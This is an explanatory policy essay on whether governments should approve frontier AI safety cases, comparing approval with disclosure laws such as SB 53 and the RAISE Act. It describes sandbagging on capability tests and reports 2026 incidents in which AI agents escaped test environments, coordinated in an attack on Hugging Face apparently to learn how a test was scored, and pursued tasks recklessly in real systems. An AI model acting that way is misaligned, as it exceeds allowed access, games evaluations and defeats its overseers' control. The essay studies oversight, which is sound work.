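# Should governments approve AI safety cases? Approval, voluntary statements and the alternatives

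## Safety cases, voluntary statements and what approval means

A safety case is a written argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. Britain introduced the method for its nuclear industry in 1965, and offshore oil, aviation and railways later adopted versions of it, as Feakins, Habli and Morgan recount in *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026). Since about 2024, researchers and several AI companies have been trying to apply the method to frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI systems, such as the Claude, GPT and Gemini families. These models could help people mount cyberattacks or build biological weapons, and they might act in ways their developers cannot control. For the most part, the developer (the company that trains the model) still decides for itself whether those risks are low enough to go ahead.

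The policy question is whether a public authority should have to read and agree with a developer's safety case before the company trains the model further, uses it or releases it. Such a requirement combines a document with a legal duty to wait for approval, but each can exist without the other. A company can write a safety case that no law requires, and a government can delay a model without asking for a safety case, roughly as the United States did in the summer of 2026.

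### The parts of a safety case

Most later work on AI safety cases takes its definition from *Safety cases for frontier AI* (Buhl, Sett and colleagues, 2024), which lists four parts. The objective is the top claim, that risk stays below some acceptable level. The arguments break that claim into smaller ones and explain why it follows if they are true. The evidence (test results, expert reviews, records of how the developer built the system) supports the smallest claims directly. The scope specifies the setting in which the case holds, including who can use the model, through what channel and under which assumptions. One sketch in the paper allows for a year of improvement from better prompting and tools. Once the model improves beyond that allowance, the old case lapses and the developer has to write a new one.

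In a safety case, the developer has to explain why its tests and practices are enough, and the reader assumes the system is unsafe until the argument persuades them otherwise. A set of good test results is therefore not a safety case, and neither is a list of best practices the company followed.

"Safe enough" is hard to define. As an illustration, Buhl and colleagues set the limit at a one-in-ten-million chance per year of an event that kills a thousand people or more. Goemans, Buhl and colleagues (2024), in *Safety case template for frontier AI*, give no number, arguing that nobody can yet reliably connect test scores to a probability of disaster. They also leave it to someone else to decide how much risk a model's benefits justify. This would presumably be the regulator's job, if there were one.

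Safety engineers complain that AI safety cases mostly arrive at the end of development, to justify releasing a model that already exists. In older industries, the case begins at design and continues until the operator retires the system. Feakins and colleagues point out that an aircraft engine's safety depends on the choices its makers made throughout development as well as on the absence of crashes in testing. An authority that first sees an AI safety case at release can refuse approval, but it is too late to ask for a different training method.

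### A small example

A safety case might claim that "this model does not materially help a novice carry out a serious cyberattack". Most of this example comes from Goemans and colleagues, who argue that the model could not give such help even with every safeguard switched off. This is called an inability argument, and it is the simplest kind to make.

The developer first has to pin down the words. The novice becomes a technical non-expert who wants to find and exploit software flaws in critical national infrastructure. "Materially help" becomes lifting that person to the level of a cybersecurity apprentice, the next grade of attacker up. The case then looks something like this:

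- Offered through the company's own servers to anyone with an account, the model does not lift a non-expert to apprentice level.
  - With the model's help, non-experts score below apprentices on a set of flaw-finding tasks and a set of flaw-exploiting tasks. *Evidence:* the scores, and an independent check of them.
  - The tasks are a fair stand-in for real attacks, and the pass mark is in the right place. *Evidence:* expert opinion, and trials in which non-experts and apprentices attempt the same tasks with only a search engine.
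  - The testers got the model's best work out of it. *Evidence:* records of the prompts, tools and extra training they tried, which an outsider has reviewed.
  - No easier route to serious harm is missing from the list. *Evidence:* a risk analysis, ideally one that a national cybersecurity agency has read, since some attack methods are secret.

The tasks are usually capture-the-flag exercises, in which the player breaks into a practice system to find a hidden string of characters. A computer can grade them by checking whether the player found the string. In an invented example, apprentices solve 40% of the tasks, non-experts alone solve 10%, and non-experts with the model solve 15%. On these numbers, the claim appears to hold by a wide margin.

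A reviewer would first ask who chose the tasks, because a developer that wants to release the model has a motive to pick exercises the model does badly on. The reviewer would also ask whether the volunteers tried as hard as a criminal would. The testers may have given the model only a chat window, when a debugger and a week of prompt-tuning could have raised the 15% to 45%. This last failure, called under-elicitation, is probably the one to look for first, because a poorly run test can make a dangerous model score as low as a harmless one. Even a diligent tester may lack what an attacker has, such as a private collection of unpublished flaws to train the model on. A model might also sandbag, which means deliberately doing worse on a test than it could, though Goemans and colleagues thought the models of 2024 very unlikely to manage that.

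The template's structure has other weaknesses. No one can test in advance for new kinds of attack, so the template relies on the developer to monitor the model after release and withdraw it if necessary. But harm might occur before monitoring detects it, and a company has strong reasons not to withdraw a product that is earning money. Feakins and colleagues object that the template attaches evidence to its claim about new attacks without an argument connecting the two. Evidence that a company has a monitoring plan is not enough reason to believe that no new attack will succeed. If the developer published the model's weights (the file of numbers that makes up the model), it could not take them back, and the same scores would support much less.

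The main reason to write the claim out this way is to let readers see exactly where it could be wrong. These objections identify such places, but none of them shows that the model is dangerous.

The example also makes the method look a little stronger than it is, because developers can no longer make this argument for their best models. In the 2026 system card for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, Anthropic reports the strongest cyber capabilities of any model it had released. For models like these, the developer must argue that safeguards will stop misuse or that the model will not use its abilities badly. Both are harder to establish than a lack of ability. Developers can still make a similar argument for less capable models. Anthropic, for example, justifies the safeguards on Sonnet 5 by noting that it is much less capable at cyber tasks than Mythos 5.

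### What companies publish now

Most readers never see a safety case, only a launch announcement that may contain a sentence or two about safety. When Anthropic released Mythos 5 and Fable 5, it wrote that misaligned behaviour in its own automated assessment "was low, and similar to that of Opus 4.8", and referred readers to the system card for details. Nobody outside the company has to check such a statement before it is published. If it turns out to be false, the company is embarrassed and perhaps sued under the general law on deception. California's 2025 transparency law, SB 53, also forbids materially false statements about catastrophic risk.

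The system card is the test report that a developer publishes with a model. It contains much of the evidence a safety case would need, along with the company's own conclusions. Developers invite outsiders to do some of the checking. For Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, Anthropic reports that METR, an independent group that evaluates models, reached findings consistent with its own. In the same card, Anthropic rates the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment as "low rather than very low", because incidents in cybersecurity tests had made it less sure. In the card for the earlier Mythos 5, Anthropic (2026) had corrected the summary from "low" to "very low" to match the body of the report. To its credit, the company disclosed both changes, but it didn't need anyone outside to accept them. Under an approval rule, a reviewer would presumably have to reassess the safety case if the headline risk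 rating changed.

Some developers have gone beyond test reports. Anthropic has published a structured argument that Claude Opus 4 posed little risk of sabotage, and Google DeepMind has published one that its models could not do severe harm by secretly working against their users. Each is a safety case or close to it, but covers only one risk and was written voluntarily.

In a safety framework, a developer states which capabilities it would treat as dangerous and promises what it will do when a future model reaches them. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* compares three early frameworks and finds that all of them include tests for dangerous capabilities and conditions for halting development. A framework covers everything the company builds, whereas a safety case covers one system. Buhl and colleagues insist that, in a safety case, the developer must show both that the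 model complies with the framework and that compliance keeps the risk acceptable. Frameworks began as purely voluntary documents, but SB 53 and the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI now specify what a framework must contain (METR, 2025). Where neither applies, a company can rewrite its framework at any time, and if it breaks the framework, it answers mainly to public opinion.

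Many frameworks exist because of pledges that sixteen companies, including Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI and xAI, made at the AI summit in Seoul in May 2024. AGORA's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024) reproduces the text. The companies promised to set thresholds for intolerable risk and, in the extreme, "not to develop or deploy a model or system at all" if they could not stay below them. But each company sets its own thresholds and judges for itself whether it has crossed them. It promises to explain how, "if at all", outsiders are involved, its approach "may evolve", and the text contains no penalty. There was already some reason to doubt that companies would keep such pledges. Four developers had agreed at the previous summit, at Bletchley Park, to let governments test their models before release, and Computer Weekly's *AI Seoul Summit 16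 AI firms make voluntary safety commitments* (2024) relays a report that three of them had yet to do so.

Wildeford argues in *The promises and perils of voluntary commitments for AI safety* that pledges still have some effect, because they put a company's reputation at stake and because, once a practice becomes common, a court may treat failure to follow it as negligence. He also notes that a company can easily abandon a pledge. Google promised in 2018 not to build AI for weapons and removed the promise in 2025.

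The newest pledge adds an external auditor. In September 2026 the heads of several leading AI companies signed an accord at the White House, which President Trump called "morally binding". *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard, 2026) lists its terms as internal controls, an independent external auditor, and a board committee to read the auditor's reports. *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* (Stan, 2026) reports that the companies have since agreed to hire the auditors by 31 December. An auditor might well catch a bad test, but the company hires the auditor, and those terms don't require the company to hold back a model when the auditor objects.

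### From no duty to approval

The law can ask more than this, by degrees. The table runs from the weakest arrangement to the strongest.

| Arrangement | What the developer must do | Who must show what | If the authority does nothing |
|---|---|---|---|
| No duty | Obey general law only | Anyone harmed must prove fault in court afterwards | The model goes out |
| Disclosure | Publish safety information | The developer must show its reasoning; critics must find the errors | The model goes out |
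| Filing | Send that information to a regulator | The developer must justify itself to an official reader; the regulator must find the errors | The model goes out |
| Power to stop | Obey an order if one comes | The government must show that the model is dangerous | The model goes out |
| Approval | Wait for a yes | The developer must show that the model is safe | The model waits |

The last column is the quickest way to tell the kinds of law apart. A regulator that is slow, understaffed or fooled lets the model through under everything short of approval, but holds it up under approval, even if the model is safe.

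How much a developer must explain is separate from whether it must wait for approval. Under the EU's code of practice, a company sends the regulator a report with a detailed justification of why the model's risks are acceptable. The report's content is close to a safety case, but legally it is a filing, not a request for approval.

A power to stop can also require less of the government than the table suggests. On 12 June 2026 the US Commerce Department used export controls against Fable 5 and Mythos 5, days after their release. In a statement quoted by Willison (2026), Anthropic complained that the government's letter "did not provide specific details" of the security concern. The company shut off both models for all customers that day and restored access to Fable 5 on 1 July (*Fable's Return and Fallout*). The government therefore hardly had to meet the burden of proof it carried in principle.

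Approval can come at different stages. Among the bills before the US Congress, Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026), in *The strongest AI bills yet*, read the MONITOR Act as requiring approval before release, and the SAFE and FRONTIER bills as giving the government a power to block. Wilkins (2026), in *Democrats Considering Crackdown That Would Require Government Permission to Train AI Models*, describes the Ban Superintelligence Act as applying much earlier, by requiring a company to get a permit before it works on advanced AI.

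Current American practice does not fit neatly into any row. The executive order of 2 June 2026, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026), invites developers to give the government up to 30 days' access before they share a model with other partners, and expressly disclaims any "mandatory governmental licensing". The action against Anthropic followed ten days later. Two weeks after that, OpenAI limited the launch of GPT-5.6 at the government's request and released the model widely only once officials had agreed. The Center for American Progress, in *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, concludes that the scheme is voluntary in name only, and the Foundation for American Innovation's *What Should Be Done* (2026) reaches much the same conclusion. Two episodes are weak evidence of a system, but a developer planning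 its next launch would be unwise to ignore them. The scheme still lacks a safety case. The government had not published its framework as of October (Conner, *The Many Open Questions*, 2026), so outsiders cannot tell what a developer would have to prove.

Whether governments should go further and require approval based on a safety case depends on four disputed questions. The most basic is whether anyone can write a sound case for a frontier model. If the gaps in the cyberattack example cannot be closed, requiring a case produces what safety engineers call paper safety, a document written only to get approved. The second is what the record of nuclear power, offshore oil and aviation shows. Some people read it as proof that approval prevents disasters, and others as a warning about regulators who come to rely on the companies they oversee. The third is whether a public office could hire and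 keep people able to notice that a test was too easy, when developers want the same people and pay them more. The fourth is whether approval is worth its drawbacks. Even when it works well, it delays benefits, lets developers elsewhere gain ground, and gives power to whoever grants permission.

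## The argument for requiring government approval

The argument for approval starts from what could happen if a developer misjudges a model. It usually runs like this:

1. A frontier model could do harm that is very large and that nobody can undo.
2. The developer knows more about the model than anyone else does, and it makes money by releasing it.
3. A developer that holds a model back to check it loses ground to rivals that don't.
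4. So the developer should have to prove the model safe to someone outside the company who has the authority to refuse.

Someone can accept the first three claims and still reject the fourth. Some of the best-known advocates of stricter safety seem to stop short of endorsing it, so it matters what each of them asks for.

### How well the claims hold up

Most products need no permit. If a toaster catches fire, the maker recalls it, pays for the damage and builds a better one. Trial and error like this works well only while every error is small enough to recover from. AI companies have mostly relied on it too, and OpenAI calls it "iterative deployment". David Robinson, who led transparency work on OpenAI's safety team, resigned in October 2026 and criticized the approach in an essay for The Atlantic. Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Safety Employee Resigns, Saying the Company's 'Culture Is Broken'* (2026)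 relays his objection that it "by its very nature, guarantees periodic failures", and that the failures grow as the systems get more capable.

It is harder to establish that an error could be too big to recover from. Sexton (2026) concedes in *Check Before Launch*, a memo for the think tank Third Way, that the catastrophic effects are "still theoretical", though the capabilities that might cause them are not. In *Burnham should regulate AI at the model level*, Ritchie cites odds given by company heads. Dario Amodei of Anthropic puts the chance that AI goes "really, really badly" at 25%, and Elon Musk of xAI puts the chance of "annihilation" at 20%. These numbers aren't measurements, and they shouldn't carry much weight as forecasts. But it is odd for someone who believes this about their own product to be the only judge of whether to release it.

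Official warnings are more careful. In November 2026 the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests models by agreement with developers, wrote to the Prime Minister that capabilities "could advance faster than the ability to oversee and control them", though it said it was highly uncertain. The Prime Minister read this out to MPs (Byrne, 2026, *Today's AI debate with Andy Burnham*) and added that Britain's cyber security centre had received more reports of AI-assisted attacks that month than in the previous six months combined. This is evidence that misuse is growing fast, though it is still some way short of a catastrophe.

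Whether the harm can be undone depends partly on how the model is released. A developer cannot take back published weights. If the model runs on the developer's own servers, the developer can switch it off within hours, as Anthropic did in June 2026, but this does not undo damage that users have already caused. The first claim is therefore strongest for open-weight models and for any model that could cause its worst harm within a few days.

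The second claim, that the developer knows most, can be used to argue both for and against requiring approval. The economist Steven Shavell argued in *Liability for Harm versus Regulation of Safety* (1984) that letting victims sue afterwards works badly when the harm could exceed everything the company owns, or when the company might never face a lawsuit. Both seem likely for an AI catastrophe. But regulation in advance works badly when the company understands the risk much better than the regulator does, as AI developers do. A safety case is meant to get around this by making the developer explain what it knows. This only helps if the reader can tell when the developer has left something out.

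Developers sometimes hold back a model despite their interest in releasing it, but nothing obliges them to do so. Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI safety staffer quits, urges nuclear-style safeguards* that OpenAI shelved the launch of GPT-6.1 Astra in the week that Robinson resigned, because the model had failed the company's own safety tests. Earlier in the year, Anthropic judged its Mythos model too dangerous for general release and gave it first to selected businesses so that they could prepare their defences. Ritchie objects that American executives made this decision and the British government had no formal say in it, but doesn't say that the decision was wrong.

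The best evidence on competition comes from Anthropic. In earlier versions of its safety framework, the Responsible Scaling Policy, the company committed to pause if its safeguards fell behind its models. In the third version, of February 2026, it turned much of this into a recommendation for the whole industry and kept a shorter list of things it would do regardless of its rivals. Anthropic reasoned that the world might end up less safe if a careful developer paused while less careful ones carried on. That may well be right. The change is also what we would expect if the argument for approval is correct, because a promise to stop is hardest to keep when rivals are close behind. Jack Clark, one of Anthropic's founders, argued in a remark that Ritchie quotes that if it matters so much when a company changes its own rules, this is "a giant flashing sign that it should be a regulated thing".

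But competition is a reason for any rule that binds all the rivals equally, including a disclosure law or heavy liability. A national rule also binds only the companies that the country can reach. The House of Commons Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee's *Guardrails for growth* (2026) says that firms based in the United States and China develop most of the leading models, outside British jurisdiction. Britain could keep those models out, but it could not stop anyone from building them.

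Two more things must be true to justify requiring approval. The harm that approval prevents must outweigh the cost of waiting, and a power to stop must come too late to prevent the same harm. Suppose, for illustration, that one frontier model in a thousand would cause a trillion dollars of damage if released. The expected damage is then a billion dollars per model. If a reviewer would catch three in ten dangerous models before release, approval saves an expected $300 million per model. If officials with only a power to stop would act in time in two cases out of ten, they save $200 million per model without making anyone wait. Approval is the better choice only if waiting costs society less than the extra $100 million per model that it saves.

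Approval beats a power to stop when *p* × *H* × (*a* − *s*) > *d*. Here *p* is the chance that a model is dangerous, *H* is the harm, *a* and *s* are the shares of dangerous models that approval and a power to stop would each catch in time, and *d* is the extra loss from waiting, including from wrongly refusing safe models. Nobody knows these numbers, but the formula is still useful because people who favour approval tend to talk about *H*, and even a huge *H* is little reason to prefer approval if *a* and *s* are nearly equal. The argument is stronger if the harm is irreversible, which makes *s* small, and weaker if reviewers cannot spot a bad test, which makes *a* small.

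### What the supporters ask for

AI companies themselves once promoted licensing. In May 2023, Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, told a US Senate hearing that a new agency should license the most capable models. Two months later, Anderljung, Barnhart, Korinek and colleagues, some of whom worked at OpenAI and Google DeepMind, published *Frontier AI Regulation* (2023). They gave three reasons why frontier models are hard to regulate: dangerous abilities can appear unexpectedly, a developer cannot easily make a released model safe against misuse, and models spread quickly. They wanted safety standards, a duty to register and report, and some way to enforce compliance. They discussed requiring a licence to develop or deploy a model as one way to enforce compliance and a supervisor with enforcement powers as another, although people often cite the paper simply as a call for licensing.

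*Affirmative safety* (2024), by Wasil, Clymer, Krueger and colleagues, is closer to the argument stated above. It proposes that a developer should have to show that its activities keep certain risks below thresholds set by a regulator. The absence of known problems would not be enough. The big difference from the Seoul commitments is that they let each company set its own thresholds. The developer could draw on evidence about how the model behaves, what happens inside it, how the company trained it, and how the company is run, including its security, safety culture and emergency plans. The duty also covers development, so a regulator could refuse approval before a dangerous model exists. The proposal's weak point is the evidence, because researchers still can't reliably tell what a model is trying to do by examining its internals. A regulator that insisted on such evidence would be asking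 for something no company has.

Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at the University of California, Berkeley, called in the Guardian in June 2026 for licensing with numerical limits on risk. A numerical limit is harder to fudge than "safe enough", but developers would need a numerical estimate of risk to show that they met it, and as Goemans and colleagues argued, test scores do not yet provide one. If a regulator applied a strict limit literally, developers probably couldn't license their best models until that changed. People will see this as a flaw in the proposal or as its purpose depending on how dangerous they think those models are.

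Sexton's memo for Third Way, the clearest recent American proposal, would make vetting mandatory and keep models that fail off the market. But Sexton writes that the aim is not to give the government "a standing veto over which models reach the market". In Sexton's view, the White House already has such a veto, which it used against Anthropic's models in June, and it should be replaced with a process that treats companies alike. The government left OpenAI's GPT-5.5 alone, Sexton notes, although it had similar capabilities to Fable 5. This is a separate argument for approval, because if officials are going to block models anyway, a law can at least make them give reasons. It appeals to people who distrust the government as well as to people who distrust the companies.

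The memo calls for any decision to block a model to be "time-bound and reversible", but doesn't specify whether the developer may release the model if reviewers miss their deadline. If it may, the scheme is closer to a power to stop releases than a requirement for approval. The memo also has evaluators determine whether a model is safe, and doesn't ask the developer to write an argument that it is. In practice, this could move the burden of proof back to the government, since the evaluators would have to find the fault. They would also need far more money. Sexton thinks the US testing body, CAISI, cannot assess models systematically on its current budget.

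Ritchie proposes a similar system for Britain, with a regulator for the most powerful models and compulsory testing before deployment. The regulator would mainly enforce the Seoul commitments, which companies have already accepted. Ritchie says AISI may be the world's best fire alarm, but the building also needs sprinklers and fire exits. Companies might stop being frank with AISI if a regulator could use what they said against them, so Ritchie would keep the two bodies separate and strictly limit what they share. The voluntary arrangement has a similar weakness. If AISI tells a company about a new danger and the company does nothing, the company could be easier to sue for negligence, so it may prefer not to be told. Ritchie's regulator could block a model but wouldn't do so automatically, and it isn't clear that developers would need its approval before deployment.

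Robinson is the supporter people are most likely to misread, because his demands, as reported in two news articles, are about how a company runs itself. The headline of Chen (2026), *Former OpenAI employee says AI should be regulated like nuclear power plants*, mentions regulation, but in the passage quoted from his essay Robinson asks for "layers of redundancy and careful, time-consuming planning". In Hürriyet Daily News' *AI needs safety layers like nuclear plants*, he likewise argues that AI labs should operate like the aviation or nuclear industries, so that a human error "does not open a door to disaster".

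According to 华尔街见闻's *OpenAI「12朝元老」辞职死谏*, a Chinese retelling of the essay, Robinson recommends that AI companies draw more on safety experience from aviation and nuclear power, and that researchers develop a science that ensures models choose safely when nobody is watching before anyone builds markedly stronger systems. He also believes that the pressure for safety has to come from outside the companies. But 凤凰网's *OpenAI元老的一封离职信，揭开了奥特曼最不想承认的真相* (2026), another Chinese account, reports that he wanted to go deeper than particular rules or new laws and address the companies' culture. Nuclear plants operate under licence, so a reader could infer a case for government approval from his comparison, but it is not one of his two recommendations.

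His experience still strongly supports the earlier steps of the argument. He led the drafting of OpenAI's current safety framework and oversaw the safety reports for twelve frontier launches, and in three and a half years he never met a colleague who had worked on keeping aircraft flying or reactors from melting down. But his account also slightly weakens the case for approval, because the reports he oversaw are much like the documents a government reviewer would read, and OpenAI kept producing them while, in his view, it was not taking enough care.

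### The Commons committee's test

Britain has come closer than most countries to an official recommendation of this kind. *House of Commons Committee opens major new inquiry into AI security risks* (2026) describes how the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee took evidence in October 2026 from former OpenAI and Anthropic employees, and then from representatives of OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and Google DeepMind. The committee's report, published on 18 November, lists ten gaps in British AI safety law. The fifth is the "absence of safety-proof evidence before release", and the seventh is a "lack of powers to restrict or halt deployment". According to the report, Britain also lacks agreed risk thresholds, a legal right for the authorities to access models, and independent checks on what companies say.

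"Safety-proof evidence before release" puts the burden of proof on the developer before launch, as approval would. It falls short of approval because none of the ten gaps is the lack of a licence or permit. A law could require a developer to have proof of safety on file before releasing a model, without making it wait for an official to read and accept that proof. Many product safety laws work this way. An official who read the proof and found it inadequate could halt deployment, but the developer could go ahead unless the official acted. In the terms of the earlier table, the two gaps together call for a strong filing duty backed by a power to stop.

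The Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee agrees with the supporters of approval on one point, that decisions about which risks society should accept "must ultimately rest with Government, accountable to Parliament". A government could follow this principle by setting the risk thresholds itself and leaving companies to show afterwards that they had met them, which would already be a large change.

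The government has not promised even this much. At the Labour Party's 2026 conference, the AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, said he would not "do a bill for the sake of doing a bill", partly because copyright law already made it illegal to develop a frontier language model in Britain. Breese (2026), in *UK wants to lead the world on frontier AI safety*, quotes a lawyer who thinks that Narayan overstated the law. In any case, copyright limits on training in Britain do little to restrict a model that a company trains in California and offers to British customers. On 30 November, the Prime Minister set out four principles for a global discussion: human control, transparency, independent verification, and AI for good. Under the third, outside experts would check how developers manage risk, and might work inside the labs. None of the four would require a company to wait for government approval.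 He also said that leading AI companies, including Anthropic, had told him that "intervention is needed", a phrase that does not specify what kind.

### The broken promises and the escaped agents

Supporters of approval say events in 2026 showed that voluntary statements are unreliable. Their evidence includes Anthropic's rewritten pledge and a report that the company released a model in September 2026 that AISI had not tested. If the report is right, Anthropic broke no law, because AISI has no legal right to see a model. The Commons committee warned that voluntary cooperation "does not guarantee access to new models before release". One missed test is weak evidence that the model was dangerous, but it is better evidence that a government relying on goodwill can find out too late that it was not given access.

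The incidents of that summer are a different kind of evidence. The companies wrongly thought their models were working inside closed test environments. In July, OpenAI agents taking part in a cybersecurity test escaped the test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share models and data. METR's investigation, published in August, found that about 1,200 supposedly isolated agents had been in contact with one another and that about 700 of them joined the attack. They seem to have done so mainly to learn how the test was scored. OpenAI called the break-in a "warning shot". In a letter to the AI minister, *AI safety and ARIA governance* (House of Commons, 2026), the chair of the Commons science committee asked whether voluntary commitments were still sufficient after the break-in.

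Between late July and early September, Anthropic disclosed four incidents in which Claude models entered real outside systems during cybersecurity tests. The company had told the models they were in a simulation, but a configuration mistake had connected them to the internet. In *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (September 2026), Anthropic judged that the models had behaved badly, because they discounted signs that their surroundings were real and pursued their tasks recklessly. It found no attempt at concealment. Breese notes that by October there were also reports of agents from American labs attacking government bodies in Australia, the United States and Canada.

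Perhaps the most worrying detail is that OpenAI strengthened its safeguards after the Hugging Face break-in and they soon failed again, according to the account of Robinson's essay in 华尔街见闻. This time the monitoring system raised an alarm, but nothing shut the model down automatically. A person ended the training run by hand two and a half hours later.

OpenAI told Robinson that it is tightening security in its research and testing systems, working more with outside testers and improving its live monitoring. It also said it was making sure that its models do not become more capable than it can safely manage, Constantin reports. These measures are sensible, but the statements are voluntary, so they do little to answer someone who objects that nobody outside the company has to check them.

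### What a reviewer could have caught

Suppose that Britain or the United States had required approval of safety cases at the start of 2026, and that the reviewers worked only from documents. They would have dealt with the broken promises almost automatically. If the law had required a test by AISI, a submission without one would have been incomplete, and the model's release would have been delayed. Anthropic could still have rewritten its framework, but the regulator's threshold would not have changed. Approval works best against broken promises like these because the reviewer needs the authority to refuse but no special skill.

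A careful reader of the safety case probably had the best chance of preventing the incident in which the alarm stopped nothing. A safety case for a training run should specify who or what ends the run when the monitor finds a problem, and how quickly. The reader could then ask for the record of a drill, and a company that had never held one would have to admit it. A company that had held one might have discovered the delay itself.

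The Hugging Face break-in is a harder case. OpenAI would presumably have stated in its document that the agents were isolated from one another and from the outside world. A reviewer who believed this would have been fooled like everyone else. A more suspicious reviewer might have asked for evidence that outsiders had tried to break the isolation and failed. But if those outsiders were less inventive than the 1,200 agents, they might have reported in good faith that the isolation was sound.

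Anthropic's configuration mistake would not have appeared in any document, because a safety case describes the set-up that the company intended. Somebody had to look at the machines to find it. A reader of the safety case could still have asked what would happen if the network connection were open by accident. A single mistake was apparently enough to put the models in contact with real systems, and a safety case would normally show that there was no second barrier. A second barrier is the kind of redundancy that Robinson wants companies to learn from nuclear engineers, and a regulator could insist on one without knowing much about AI.

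Timing is a bigger problem for the usual proposals. OpenAI's break-in and Anthropic's four incidents happened during tests, and the slow shutdown happened during training. A rule requiring approval before a model is sold to the public would not have covered this work. Sexton wants oversight throughout development, but the memo's firm rule only bars the release of a model that fails. Wasil and colleagues' approach would reach further back, because it would require developers to show that development itself is safe. So would closing the fourth of the Commons committee's ten gaps, which concerns training, containment and the use of models inside the company. The summer's incidents are therefore better evidence for outside control over how companies train and test their models than for approval at launch, which is what most people calling for approval mean.

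## The argument for disclosure and voluntary testing

Opponents of approval can accept nearly everything that happened in 2026 and still think approval would be a mistake. They believe the escaped agents show that even the companies building these systems don't yet understand much about controlling them, and that a regulator would have understood even less. They would rather collect evidence quickly, make companies publish what they know, keep government testers on good terms with developers, and make the rest of society harder to attack.

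People hold this position for different reasons. Bloomberg's *Trump warns against robust regulations* (2026) quotes the President telling foreign leaders on 19 November that AI's "bad elements" need careful management, but that "we oppose any form of robust regulation". Earlier that month he had told reporters that he didn't mind guardrails, provided they did not leave the United States far behind China. The researchers Sayash Kapoor, Rishi Bommasani and Arvind Narayanan call AI transformative in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (November 2026) and expect it to keep improving quickly, but argue that its effects will arrive only as fast as people and organizations change. They want institutional reform and call society's resilience the most neglected defence. Their view is compatible with a good deal of regulation, so it would be unfair to call them allies of the White House.

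### Why approval might come too early

A regulator that approves safety cases has to judge whether each one is sufficient, and nobody yet knows what standard to apply. The 2024 template for cyberattacks gives no number for acceptable risk, and it relies on an inability argument (that the model isn't capable enough to cause serious harm), which no longer works for the best models. An official who must decide without a standard will be swayed by things such as recent news or the company's relationship with the government. The public would then pay for a licensing system that gives them little assurance.

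*Trust but Verify*, a report for the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace by Singer, Ziosi and colleagues (2026), calls the underlying problem an "evidence dilemma". Governments that act too early may entrench policies that don't work, while governments that wait may leave people exposed to serious risks. The report recommends starting with laws that produce evidence. Because companies hold most of the expertise, these laws would let them design their own risk management, require them to disclose the evidence behind it, and give public bodies some power to check.

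A related worry is that an early law would lock in weak methods. Suppose Congress had passed an approval law in 2024 that required the best test then available, which measured whether a model lifts novices to the level of apprentice hackers. An agency would have spent 2025 hiring people to run that test. By 2026 the leading models would have failed it, and the agency would have had no agreed way to judge their safeguards. Wildeford points to the US National Environmental Policy Act, under which full reviews can take more than four or five years and have delayed clean energy projects that would have helped the environment.

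But an approval law need not name a method. It could require the developer to show that risk is below some limit and let the developer decide how to show it, a flexibility that is one reason safety engineers like safety cases. Such a law would mostly answer the worry about freezing methods, but it would make the first worry worse, because the less the law specifies, the more depends on the judgement of an official who has no standard to apply.

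Supporters of disclosure also say that practice usually comes before law. Wildeford notes that airlines adopted safety standards through their own associations before the US government turned them into rules, and trying a practice voluntarily is an easy way to learn whether it works. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* similarly describes American states as laboratories for different kinds of AI law. Wildeford doubts there is time to move from voluntary practice to law in this way, though, because aviation had decades and AI companies in close competition may abandon good practices before they become compulsory. He treats voluntary commitments as a stage on the way to binding rules, so he is at most a temporary ally of people who oppose them.

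### What California and New York require

California's disclosure law, *SB 53* (2025), has been in force since 1 January 2026. It applies to any company that has trained, or begun to train, a model using more than 10^26 arithmetic operations. Most of the duties fall only on a "large frontier developer", meaning one that, with its affiliates, also had revenue above $500 million in the previous calendar year.

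The law addresses catastrophic risk, which it defines as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion of damage, in a single incident. The definition only covers harm that the model contributes to by giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, carrying out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evading the control of its developer or user.

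A large developer has five main duties:

1. It must publish a safety framework and comply with it. The framework describes how the company sets its danger thresholds, chooses safeguards, uses outside assessors, protects its model weights and manages the risks of internal deployment. If the company changes the framework materially, it has 30 days to publish the new version and its reasons.
2. By the time it releases a new frontier model, it must publish a report that summarizes its risk assessments, their results and the part outsiders played. A system card can serve as this report.
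3. Every three months, or on another reasonable schedule that it chooses, it must send California's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal deployment.
4. It must report a "critical safety incident" to the same office within 15 days of discovering it. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, it must tell a suitable authority within 24 hours.
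5. It must not make materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk or about its compliance with its own framework.

Smaller frontier developers have to publish a more basic report, disclose incidents and avoid misleading the public about catastrophic risk. But the penalty clause mentions only large developers, so it's unclear what would happen to a small one that ignored the law. The law also protects employees who report dangers, and it doesn't make developers wait for the state to review their documents before releasing a model.

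New York's RAISE Act is similar in its amended form. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the original in December 2025 but complained that it imposed broad obligations "without adequate specificity", according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). She had already agreed changes with the legislature to bring it closer to California's law, and she signed them on 27 March 2026. The act covers models "developed, deployed, or operating" in New York, according to the legal briefing *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act* notes that enforcement does not start until January 2027.

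| | SB 53, California | RAISE Act, New York |
|---|---|---|
| In force | 1 January 2026 | 1 January 2027 |
| Computing threshold | More than 10^26 operations | The same |
| Revenue line for large developers | More than $500 million | The same |
| Main documents | Safety framework, launch report, summaries of internal risk assessments | Safety framework, quarterly summaries of internal risk assessments |
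| Deadline for incidents | 15 days, or 24 hours if life is in imminent danger | 72 hours, or 24 hours if life is in imminent danger |
| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million for a first violation |
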